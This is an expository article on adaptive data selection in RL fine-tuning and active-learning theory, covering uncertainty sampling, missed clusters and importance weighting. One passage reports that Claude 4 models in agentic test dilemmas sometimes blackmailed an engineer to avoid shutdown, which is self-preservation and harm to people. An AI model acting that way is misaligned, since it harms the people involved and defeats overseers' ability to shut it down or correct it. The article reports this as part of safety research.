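# Adaptive data selection in RL fine-tuning and the regions of behavior it may neglect

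## What is selected during fine-tuning, and what it means to neglect a region

Language models go through two broad stages of training. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network so that it follows instructions, declines harmful requests or works through tasks with tools. Much of fine-tuning now uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer changes the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers increasingly use the results so far to decide, during training, what to label and what to train on next. This adaptive data selection saves a good deal of labor and computing, but it can also leave parts of the input space out of training without anyone having chosen to do so.

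The policy is the model being trained, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A rollout is one response that the current policy generates for a prompt or, when the policy uses tools, one whole trajectory of actions and results. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes RL fine-tuning as a generate–evaluate–update loop in which the policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer updates the policy, which then generates the next batch.

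The two main families of methods differ in where the score comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the policy is then trained to increase that score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to relate scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the RLVR reward as 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise, which limits the method to tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics.

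Human comparisons are expensive, and in RLVR, generating rollouts takes up much of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues cite studies in which generation takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step, and their own measurements range from 49% to 58%. Adaptive selection can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated their models as labels arrived and used uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched an ordinary RLHF run on 200,000, although the labels came from a large reward model instead of human raters.

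### A pool with a rare region

A region is a set of inputs that call for similar behavior. For example, a pool of 10,000 prompts might include 100 requests in Welsh, with the rest in English, and those 100 form a region. The target distribution D(x) is the distribution of inputs on which the developer wants the finished policy to behave well, and ρ(x) is the chance that prompt x comes up during training. In this example, the region makes up 1% of both. The two can differ, and a developer who leaves a region out of the pool has neglected it before any selection takes place.

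A selection rule is the procedure that decides, from the training history, which inputs annotators label or the policy trains on next. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, write that history as Hₜ: every batch chosen up to step t, together with the rewards that came back. The selection probability pₜ(x) is the chance that the rule picks x when x comes up, given Hₜ. The effective training distribution eₜ(x) is the distribution of inputs that actually contribute to updates after selection. If every selected input contributes, then

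eₜ(x) ∝ ρ(x) · pₜ(x),

where ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side to sum to 1. Suppose the rule picks ordinary prompts with probability 0.5 and unusual ones with probability 0.05. The region's share of the effective distribution is then about 0.1%, a tenth of its share of the target.

A region is neglected if its share of the effective training distribution is zero or far below its share of the target distribution. The threshold for "far below" and the period of training to measure over are matters of judgment. Under uniform sampling in batches of 64, about 53% of batches would contain no unusual requests by chance, so their absence from individual batches is not a sign of neglect.

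Uniform sampling does not keep the effective distribution fixed either. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, the rollouts for the same prompt. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the average, and the prompt, called a zero-variance prompt, gives no reward gradient. The effective distribution therefore includes a further factor, the probability that the group's rewards differ. With a right-or-wrong reward, eight rollouts and a success rate m, that probability is 1 − m⁸ − (1 − m)⁸.

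The factor can raise or lower a region's share. Suppose unusual prompts make up 1% of the pool, and early in a run the policy solves ordinary prompts half the time and unusual ones 1% of the time. Nearly all ordinary groups then contribute, but fewer than 8% of the unusual ones do, so the region's share falls to about 0.08% even without a selection rule. If the success rates later rise to 95% and 50%, two thirds of the ordinary groups are all correct and drop out, and the region's share rises to about 2.9%. These shares only roughly approximate influence on the weights because, as Shen and colleagues note, the formula counts which groups contribute but not how strongly each one does.

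### Where selection enters

In RLHF, selection can happen when choosing which comparisons to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline for building preference datasets that is designed to label only the most informative response pairs. Asghari and colleagues go through all their training prompts in random order and use the uncertainty estimate only to choose which responses the rater compares. That step can't exclude any region of prompts, but it may exclude a kind of response. Other methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues also select the prompts. An error at this stage first affects the reward model, then the policy trained against it.

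Prompts are selected again when they go into the policy update. Some of this selection happens once, before RL begins. For the first version of the system in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), the developers ran each question 16 times through the starting checkpoint and kept those with between 1 and 15 successes. In the example, where the success rate on unusual requests is 1%, such a filter would remove about 85 of the 100 unusual requests and almost none of the ordinary prompts. For a later version, they also used intermediate checkpoints to filter the remaining data during training, which makes the selection adaptive.

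Qu and colleagues contrast two designs for adaptive prompt selection. A post-rollout filter generates responses for a large candidate batch and discards prompts after seeing their rewards. A pre-rollout filter predicts each prompt's success rate from the history and skips the unpromising ones without generating responses to them. The difference matters for neglect because a pre-rollout filter gathers no new evidence on the prompts it skips. *ReNCE* (2026) describes a training method that goes further by permanently removing a prompt from the pool once its success rate passes 80%. From then on pₜ(x) is exactly zero, and because the method no longer measures performance on that prompt, later failures cannot bring it back.

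Selection can also enter at a last point, when the tasks themselves are created. Agents train in environments, programs that pose a task, respond to the agent's actions and score the outcome, and a generator can adjust these environments to the agent's progress. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such systems. RLVE shifts toward harder problems once the agent's success rate at the current maximum difficulty passes a threshold. GenEnv rewards the generator for tasks on which the agent's success rate stays near a target band. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the policy redesigns its own environment generator. When tasks are generated in these ways, ρ itself changes with the history. Developers can count the prompts a filter rejects, since these remain in the pool, but they have no record of tasks that were never generated.

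### How a region ends up badly shaped

The clearest case of neglect is a region where nobody gathered feedback. Behavior there depends on pre-training and on whatever carries over from training elsewhere. For example, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats without tool calls. In tests that placed the models in fictional dilemmas as agents with tools, they sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible, with the model reverting to expectations about AI characters learned in pre-training. The gap came from the composition of the data rather than from an adaptive rule, and an adaptive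 rule choosing from the same data could not have closed it.

A selection rule can also neglect a region because the learner is wrongly confident there. In the setting that Liu and colleagues analyze, the information a comparison adds about the reward model is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. That factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99. A rule that selects informative comparisons will therefore skip those with near-certain outcomes, which is sensible if the certainty is justified. But the rule has to compute q from the current reward model. If that model assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer on unusual requests, the comparisons that would correct it receive some of the lowest scores in the pool. Learning theorists have an example with only four groups of inputs in which a learner converges to the wrong answer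 in this way.

An uncertainty-driven rule thus seeks out a region where the learner has no feedback and its uncertainty estimate reflects this, and may sample the region well above its 1% share, but it avoids the region if the estimate is falsely low. Predictions of prompt difficulty carry a similar risk. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) warns that a separate estimate for each prompt can lag behind the changing policy, particularly in large pools where many prompts are rarely sampled. An estimate that was once correct may therefore keep a prompt out of training after the policy has changed.

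Finally, learned behavior can drift after training on it stops. Under GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts are all correct contributes nothing, but updates on other prompts keep changing the weights that produce its answers. If the policy begins to fail on the prompt occasionally, the rewards differ again and training on it resumes. Shen and colleagues describe prompts that swing between learned and unlearned in this way. A fast decline is more dangerous because once every rollout fails, the group again has zero variance, and the prompt contributes nothing until the policy happens to produce a correct answer. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports a 450-step run with ordinary GRPO in which the policy had solved about 500 problems at some point but was getting roughly 190 of them wrong again.

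### Why neglect need not mean bad behavior

A single set of weights produces the behavior in every region, so an update on an English prompt also changes the answers to Welsh prompts. If training on ordinary requests already teaches what unusual requests require, the policy may handle the unusual ones well with hardly any training on them.

Several experiments partly support this. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts per run. Training on general chat prompts, scored by a reward model, raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 71.6% to 79.2%, while training on math problems with a verifier raised it to 79.8%. Training on math prompts transferred less well to chat. With the same reward model in both runs, it gave a win rate of 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 61.2% for training on chat prompts. The untrained model's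 win rate was 4.3%, so even in this case leaving the region out led to a smaller gain rather than a loss.

Safety training shows a comparable pattern. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned it on 500 safety examples and 500 helpfulness examples, training it to imitate good responses rather than using RL. When all the safety examples came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts, the rate of harmful responses still fell by at least 56 percentage points, though models trained on broad safety data did better.

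Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same idea with RL in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a standard training mix with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness. The resulting model beat a baseline with equal compute on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with one significant regression. The other 95% of the data was the same for both models and not confined to health. Outside health, the model therefore lacked only the special reward for beneficial behavior, which is a milder form of neglect than no training at all.

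In Claude 4, by contrast, chat training did not carry over well enough to tool use. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared five training objectives on summarization, question answering and safety, and found that performance outside the training domain depends systematically on the objective. These findings may not apply to adaptive selection, because in all these experiments people fixed the composition of the training data in advance, by topic or by format. An adaptive rule removes prompts according to the policy's successes and failures, and the prompts it drops may be the ones on which transfer is weakest.

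The claim that a region is neglected is therefore separate from the claim that the policy behaves badly there, and each needs its own evidence. To check for neglect, a developer can count the inputs from each region that contributed to updates and compare the shares with the target distribution. Checking behavior requires testing the policy on prompts from the region that were chosen without using the selection rule. Overall scores are a poor substitute because accuracy over the whole pool would fall by only 0.8 points if accuracy on the unusual requests fell from 80% to zero.

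Bad behavior can also occur in a region that training covers well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those of the test, and the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. Similarly, when Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control experiment that rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits, training on the same conversations from many domains produced no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they compared.

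## How an active learner can converge to the wrong answer

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs get labeled. Most of the theory concerns classifiers that give each input one of two labels, + or −. These classifiers are much simpler than a reward model or a policy, so we can say exactly how the learner converges to the wrong answer.

The most common active learning method is uncertainty sampling. The learner first fits a classifier to a seed set, a small random sample of labeled inputs. It then obtains the label of the input on which the classifier is least certain, refits the classifier to all the labels so far, and repeats. If the classifier draws a boundary between + and −, the least certain input is the one nearest the boundary. A learner is consistent if, given unlimited data, it converges to the best classifier available to it. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*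 (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a very small example in which uncertainty sampling is not consistent.

### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the inputs are points on a line. They fall into four groups, A, B, C and D from left to right, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner can choose only a threshold, which labels everything to the left of a boundary − and everything to the right +. A small seed set will often come entirely from A, where the labels are −, and D, where they are +. The learner then places its boundary about halfway between them, inside C. It next queries the unlabeled point nearest the boundary, which is also in C, as is every point it queries afterwards. The learner therefore converges to a boundary with 5% error, although another threshold has only 2.5%.

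These figures are enough to reconstruct the labels. The learner wrongly labels all of B as −, so B must be +, and B alone accounts for the 5% error. The learner's boundary in C therefore makes no mistakes within C, so C is − to the left of the boundary and + to the right. The better threshold lies between A and B and labels everything from B onward as +. Its 2.5% error can only come from the − part of C, which must be half of C.

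| Group | Share of data | True label | Error with the boundary in C | Error with the boundary between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | − | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | + | 5% | 0 |
| C, left half | 2.5% | − | 0 | 2.5% |
| C, right half | 2.5% | + | 0 | 0 |
| D | 45% | + | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The learner's own data shows no sign of a problem. All its labels come from A, C and D, and the boundary in C fits them all, so training error is zero. Further labels only locate the middle of C more precisely.

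### What the failure depends on

For this to happen, the seed set must miss B or contain too little of it. A seed of n random points misses B entirely with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for n = 10, 8% for n = 50 and 0.6% for n = 100. Rarer regions need larger seeds. The Welsh requests in the previous section make up 1% of the pool, so the chance of missing them entirely is still 37% at n = 100 and drops below 1% only at n = 459.

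Even a seed that includes B can lead the learner to the wrong threshold. No threshold can fit both B and the left half of C, so a learner that minimizes training errors fits whichever has more points in the seed. With 100 seed points, the left half of C outnumbers B about 13% of the time. The learner then starts with its boundary in C, and each − label it collects there adds to the better threshold's training error. The risk from an unlucky seed is therefore much greater than 0.6%.

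The failure also requires a selection rule that never returns to inputs the classifier is confident about. One repair is a sampling floor, a minimum selection probability that every input keeps. Suppose the learner draws a share u of its queries at random and the rest from its boundary in C, where half the labels come back −. Labels from B then arrive at a rate of 0.05u per query, and − labels from C at a rate of 0.025u + 0.5(1 − u). The labels from B outnumber the − labels from C only if u is above 95%. With any smaller share, the learner sees that it is wrong about B, but the more numerous − labels from C keep it from correcting the error. A floor therefore needs a correction for the skewed proportions, such as weighting each label by one divided by its selection probability.

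This outvoting happens because the problem is misspecified, meaning that no available hypothesis is exactly right. If all of C were +, the problem would be realizable, because a threshold between A and B would be exactly right. Even with the seed set that led the learner astray before, its first query in C would return +, the boundary would move left, and later queries would close in on the gap between A and B.

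Even with realizability, a more flexible learner can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose the learner may draw up to three boundaries, which is enough to label all four groups correctly, but prefers the simplest rule that fits its labels. After a seed from A and D, it would still draw one boundary in C and never query B. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) gives an example with a neural network and noise-free labels. The correct + region had two separate parts, and the random seed contained no positive example from one of them. The network was set to query points where its output was between 0.1 and 0.9. After ten rounds, it had concentrated on the part with positive examples in the seed and ignored the other. A small sampling floor would be enough to correct such a learner, because a single + from the missing part contradicts every rule that leaves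 that part out.

This failure also requires that the supply of points near the boundary not run out. In a pool of 10,000, C has only 500 points, and once the learner has labeled them all it has to look elsewhere. *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency* (Li, 2020) points out that a learner that labels an entire finite pool ends up with the same training data as random sampling, which hides the inconsistency. When Li let the learner pick the same points repeatedly, it eventually alternated between the two nearest its boundary. But active learning is meant to stop long before the pool is exhausted, and even without repeated picks, a learner with a budget of 300 labels would never leave C.

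### Judging confidence by disagreement

Cohn and colleagues traced their network's failure to how it measured uncertainty. An output near 0 or 1 shows that the current weights give a definite answer, but other weights might fit the same labels and give the opposite answer. They also noted that the usual training procedure tends to draw sharp distinctions where the network has no data.

Their remedy keeps track of the version space, the set of all hypotheses that agree with every label so far. The algorithm, which later authors call CAL after its inventors' initials, takes inputs one at a time:

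1. If all hypotheses in the version space give the new input the same label, CAL infers that label and does not pay for it.
2. If any two of them disagree, CAL asks for the true label and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong.

After a seed from A and D, every threshold between those groups is still in the version space. These thresholds disagree about all of B and C, so CAL queries points in both. It can still need far fewer labels than random sampling. In a realizable problem, finding a threshold with error below ε takes about 1/ε labels with random sampling and about log₂(1/ε) when binary search is possible. In Dasgupta's example, random sampling needs a million labels and binary search needs 20.

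CAL assumes a realizable problem, and it would still sometimes fail in the four-group example. If an input from the left half of C arrives before any input from B, its − label eliminates every threshold to its left, including the best one, and CAL then infers − for all of B. If an input from B arrives first, its + label eliminates the boundary in C instead. Inputs from B arrive twice as often as inputs from the left half of C, so CAL would fail about a third of the time.

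Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, removed the assumption. Their method, DHM, discards a hypothesis only when it does clearly worse than the best. For each new input, DHM finds the best hypothesis that labels it + and the best one that labels it −, and compares their error rates on all the data so far. If the difference exceeds an allowance Δ, DHM infers the label given by the better hypothesis. Otherwise it asks for the true label. The allowance is

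Δ = β² + β(√err₊ + √err₋),

where err₊ and err₋ are the two error rates and β shrinks roughly as √(d log n / n) after n inputs. The number d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of hypotheses is and equals 1 for thresholds.

In the four-group example, the boundary in C remains a candidate at first, so DHM keeps requesting labels in B and the left half of C, where that boundary and the best threshold disagree. Inputs from these two regions arrive in their natural proportion of two to one, and evidence against the boundary in C gradually accumulates. Once the difference between the two error rates, 5% and 2.5%, exceeds the allowance, DHM infers + for both regions. This label is wrong in the left half of C, but every hypothesis still under consideration also predicts + there, so the wrong labels change all their error rates by the same amount and don't affect their ranking. Because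 every input receives a label, either requested or inferred, the training data keep the original distribution of inputs.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting error after m inputs exceeds ν, the error of the best hypothesis, by at most a constant times (d log m)/m + √(ν d log m / m), omitting a term for the confidence level. This excess goes to zero as m grows, so the method is consistent even when the problem is misspecified. But it saves fewer labels than in the realizable case. If the excess error must be much smaller than ν, active learning still needs about ν times as many labels as passive learning.

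The allowance must also hold for every possible distribution of data, which makes it very conservative. With the published constants and 95% confidence, DHM would need about 62,000 inputs and more than 4,600 labels to rule out the boundary in C. A plain random sample of 500 would favor the better threshold more than 95% of the time. Dasgupta acknowledges that current bounds are often extremely loose and lead to far too many queries. In a ten-dimensional test, he replaced the bound with an ideal allowance that can be computed only if the best hypothesis is already known. DHM then queried fewer than 70 of 500 inputs, and after 50 queries its error was as low as ordinary learning reached with about 500 labels.

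Larger models pose a computational problem too. DHM has to find hypotheses with the fewest errors, which is intractable in general, even for linear boundaries in many dimensions. A single network also can't represent a version space, because each setting of its weights is only one hypothesis. Cohn and colleagues approximated the version space with two hypotheses that fit the labels. One classified as much of the input space as possible as positive, and the other classified as little as possible as positive. They then queried points where the two disagreed.

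### Missed clusters in text classification

Researchers who used active learning to sort documents saw the same failure in practice. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call it the missed cluster effect. If the relevant documents form separate clusters, the learner may refine its boundary around one and never sample another. They cite earlier work in which, after 100 rounds of active learning on a corpus of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters.

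The typical symptom is a classifier that is usually right about the documents it marks as relevant but finds too few of them. In the category for war and civil war, a classifier trained on all the labeled documents found 77% of the relevant ones. One trained through 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found only 54%, although 83% of the documents it marked as relevant were relevant. Low recall can have other causes, but here the researchers found relevant documents that the classifier had missed. After 50 rounds, they searched the unlabeled pool for ten terms typical of the labeled set. Relevant documents were about 15 times as common among the results as in the pool, and the classifier had rejected most of them.

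Restricting later queries to such search results raised recall by a relative 28% in that category and by 5.1% on average over 43 categories. It made no difference for the smallest categories, where the learner had initially found very few relevant documents. *AnchorAL* (2024) describes a similar method that picks labeled examples from each class in every round and looks for new queries among unlabeled examples that resemble them, so that the learner does not overfit its initial boundary.

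An active learner may eventually find a group it has missed. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) trained classifiers to mark names in text and built a test corpus in which one type of name made up only 0.6% of the words. They started with a seed of 20 sentences that contained no names. The learner soon became good at the common type but missed the rare one for more than 4,000 labeled words, with high confidence in its wrong answers. Then it happened to query a few rare names because they looked like uncertain cases of the common type. Its confidence fell, it queried more of them, and accuracy on the rare type rose steeply. If annotation had stopped earlier, the classifier would have done well on the common type but recognized almost none of the rare one.

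That recovery depended on some resemblance between the two types. The learner could also find the rare type if it selected larger units to label. Tomanek and colleagues had it select whole sentences instead of single words in a biomedical corpus, where 26% of the sentences with a common name also contained a rare one. It collected rare names along with common ones, and the problem largely disappeared. Selecting sentences did not help in the artificial corpus, where the two types never shared a sentence, and the learner passed over the rare type for almost 30,000 words.

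A developer without separate test data may not notice that an active learner has converged to the wrong answer. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, found that the bias in an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a category. They also gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes this bias, but they identified several situations where active learning still works.

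### Uncertainty sampling as descent on the error rate

Uncertainty sampling nevertheless sometimes beats training on all the data. The 1994 paper that introduced the method reported that, for 6 of its 10 text categories, a classifier trained on 999 chosen examples did better than one trained on all 319,463 (quoted in Mussmann and Liang, 2018, *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*). This suggests that a biased sample does more than lose information.

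They explain this by a mismatch between the goal of training a classifier and the loss that learners minimize. The goal is a low error rate, also called zero-one loss because each input counts as 0 or 1 mistakes. Minimizing it directly is intractable, so learners use a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Points far from the decision boundary also affect the substitute, so the classifier that minimizes it over all the data may not have the lowest error rate.

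A small shift of the boundary changes the error rate only through the points it passes over. The slope of the error rate therefore depends entirely on inputs near the boundary, and those are the ones that uncertainty sampling selects. Close to the boundary the substitute loss is nearly a straight line, so each selected point pushes on the parameters with about the same force. Mussmann and Liang prove that, on average,

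E[∇ℓ(z, θ)] = η ∇Zᵣ(θ),

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) is the substitute loss on the selected point z, Zᵣ is the error rate smoothed over a band of width r around the boundary, and η is a positive number. Adding a label and refitting thus amounts, on average, to a step downhill on the smoothed error rate. Under further conditions, including a seed set and a regularization penalty that both grow with the label budget, the learner converges to a point where the slope of Zᵣ is zero.

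Such a point need not have the lowest error. In the four-group example, the error is 2.5% with the boundary between A and B, rises to 7.5% between B and C, falls to 5% in the middle of C and rises to 7.5% on the other side of C. A learner that starts in the middle of the line and moves the boundary toward lower error stops in C. Mussmann and Liang accept this as the explanation of Dasgupta and Hsu's example and state that their own results do not guarantee that a learner reaches the best classifier.

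They demonstrated both sides with four clusters of artificial data in two dimensions. The error rate had four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and at each one the classifier mislabeled one whole cluster. Random sampling led to an error rate of about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from only two labeled points and could reach any of the four minima, depending on which points it started with. Its error rate could therefore be half that of random sampling or twice as high.

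The advantage was less common on real data. Mussmann and Liang ran uncertainty sampling 2,860 times on 22 datasets, starting from seed sets of 2 to 7,000 points. On most datasets, its average error was higher than random sampling's at most seed sizes. Both the average error and its spread fell as the seed set grew, and Mussmann and Liang suggest that larger seed sets may let uncertainty sampling avoid the bad local minima.

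No straight boundary classifies all four clusters in their artificial example correctly. Even the best one misclassifies the smallest cluster, which holds 10% of the data, because that produces the fewest errors. Better data selection cannot change this as long as the learner can use only straight boundaries and every input counts equally.

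## Importance weighting and the guarantees it gives

Importance weighting corrects the imbalance that keeps a sampling floor alone from rescuing the learner in the four-group example. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, IWAL, which works for any loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Inputs arrive one at a time, and at each step t the learner does the following:

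1. It receives an input xₜ without its label.
2. It computes a selection probability pₜ from xₜ and the history so far.
3. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability pₜ. On heads, it requests the label yₜ and stores the example with weight 1/pₜ. On tails, it stores nothing.
4. It picks the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

After T inputs, the weighted estimate of a hypothesis's loss is

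L̂(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where Qₜ is 1 if the coin came up heads and 0 otherwise. The sum is divided by the number of inputs, including those without a label.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true average loss L(h). Once the history, the input and its label are fixed, pₜ is fixed too. Since Qₜ equals 1 with probability pₜ and 0 otherwise, the expected value of Qₜ/pₜ is pₜ · (1/pₜ) = 1. Each term therefore has the expected value ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ), just as if the learner had labeled everything. The argument requires that the coin not depend on the unseen label and that pₜ be greater than zero. If these conditions hold, the selection rule can be as adaptive as the developer likes.

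The weights restore only the distribution in which inputs arrive, so they cannot bring back a region that is missing from the pool.

### The four-group example with weights

Suppose the learner starts with its boundary in the middle of C, labels every input from C and labels all other inputs with a floor of 0.1. Inputs from B, the group it overlooked before, make up 5% of arrivals, and it labels a tenth of them. It therefore gets a label from B once in 200 draws on average, with weight 10. In 1,000 draws it can expect the following:

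| Group | Inputs | Labels | Weight of each label | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| C, left half | 25 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| C, right half | 25 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| D | 450 | 45 | 10 | 450 |

Without weights, the boundary in C makes 5 mistakes, all in B, and the better threshold makes 25, all in the left half of C, so the learner keeps the worse boundary. With weights, the totals are 50 and 25, which match the true error rates of 5% and 2.5%, so the learner switches to the better threshold.

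The switch takes time because it depends on a handful of heavily weighted labels. If the learner keeps to this selection rule, the better threshold has about an 86% chance of having the lower weighted error after 1,000 draws, and a 95% chance after 2,000. By then the learner has requested about 290 labels. A plain random sample would need roughly 350 for the same confidence, so in this example the weighted learner reaches the right answer but saves few labels.

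### How close the estimate comes

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run. Beygelzimer and colleagues limit the error in their Theorem 1. If the learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses and every selection probability is at least pₘᵢₙ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H satisfies

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ (√2/pₘᵢₙ) · √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/T).

The right-hand side goes to zero as T grows. The loss of the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss exceeds that of the best available hypothesis by at most twice this amount, so the method is consistent even if the problem is misspecified.

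The proof treats the estimation error as a random walk. For a fixed hypothesis h, let Uₜ = (Qₜ/pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ) − L(h). Given everything that happened before step t, the expected value of Uₜ is zero, however the learner chose pₜ. The running total of the Uₜ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its current value. No step is larger than 1/pₘᵢₙ in size, so by Azuma's inequality the total after T steps exceeds λ√T/pₘᵢₙ in size with probability below 2e^(−λ²/2). Choosing λ = √(2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))) makes this bound δ/|H| for each hypothesis, so the probability that the total exceeds λ√T/pₘᵢₙ in size for any hypothesis in H is at most δ.

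*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) refines such bounds by replacing the size of H with a measure of how much the final model's losses reveal about which examples it was trained on. This can give a better bound for a large model that memorizes little. However, the bound still requires a positive floor, grows in proportion to 1/pₘᵢₙ, and holds only on average over many runs. The paper lists high-probability guarantees and reinforcement learning among the open problems.

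### Choosing the selection probability

Theorem 1 covers any rule that respects the floor, including a poor one. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a specific rule, loss-weighting, which needs no floor. The learner keeps a set Hₜ of surviving hypotheses, those whose weighted loss has stayed within an allowance Δₜ of the lowest, and sets

pₜ = max [ℓ(f(xₜ), y) − ℓ(g(xₜ), y)],

where the maximum runs over all pairs f, g in Hₜ and all labels y. The learner therefore requests a label often if the survivors make very different predictions, and never if they all have the same loss whatever the label is. With zero-one loss, pₜ is always 0 or 1.

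The allowance is Δₜ = √((8/t) ln(2t(t+1)|H|²/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the best hypothesis always survives, and the loss of the hypothesis the learner picks after T inputs exceeds the best hypothesis's loss by at most 2Δ_(T−1). The learner needs no floor on pₜ because it only compares surviving hypotheses. Two survivors never differ in loss on xₜ by more than pₜ, so their weighted difference is at most 1, even when pₜ is tiny. When pₜ is zero, all survivors have the same loss on xₜ, so the missing label could not have changed their ranking.

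The allowance is at least as conservative as DHM's. With 100 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, Δₜ takes about 500,000 inputs to fall below 2.5 percentage points, the gap between the two thresholds in the four-group example. Beygelzimer and colleagues also tried a more optimistic allowance of 1/√t when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With either allowance, the learner requested fewer than a third of the 2,000 labels and did about as well as one that saw them all.

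Keeping a set of surviving hypotheses is impractical for large models. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, point out that it is also brittle, because one approximation error can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. Instead of keeping such a set, their algorithm trains two hypotheses on the weighted data for each new input, the best one overall and the best one that gives this input the opposite label. It computes the gap G between their weighted errors. When G is small, both labels fit the data almost equally well, and the learner always requests the label. For larger gaps, the selection probability after k inputs is roughly proportional to (1/G² + 1/G) · (log k)/k.

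In the four-group example, this rule would find B even without a floor. If all the labels so far come from A and D, a threshold between A and B fits them as well as one in C does. The gap for an input from B is then zero, so the learner requests its label.

The selection probability never reaches zero, but it can become very small. With the constants from the paper's experiments and a gap of 0.1, it is about 11% after 100,000 inputs and 1.3% after a million. If a region makes up 0.1% of the inputs and the gap stays at 0.1, the learner gets fewer than 30 labels from that region between the 100,000th input and the millionth. The algorithm is still consistent, and its error bound after n inputs is roughly the same as that of an ordinary learner with n labels. Its weighted data also give unbiased error estimates for hypotheses outside the set it was choosing from.

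### When the selection probability is zero

Now suppose the rule never selects anything in a region R. Let P(R) be the region's share of the inputs and L_R(h) the average loss of h there. Inputs outside R contribute their loss on average, as before. Inside R, the coin never comes up heads, so every term is zero. The expected value of the weighted estimate is therefore

E[L̂(h)] = L(h) − P(R) · L_R(h).

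The estimate omits only the loss in R, which amounts to treating every hypothesis as perfect there. If the learner never labels B in the four-group example, the estimated error is 0% for the boundary in C and 2.5% for the better threshold. The learner therefore chooses the boundary in C, and more data without labels from B only makes it more certain of that wrong choice.

If a learner never labels anything in a region R, reweighting its other examples cannot make up for the missing labels. Two worlds could differ only in the labels inside R, with every + in one a − in the other. The learner would receive the same data with the same probability in both, so any weighting of those data that led to the right answer about R in one world would lead to the wrong answer in the other. To draw conclusions about R, the learner needs outside knowledge, such as an assumption that inputs in R resemble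 others it has labeled.

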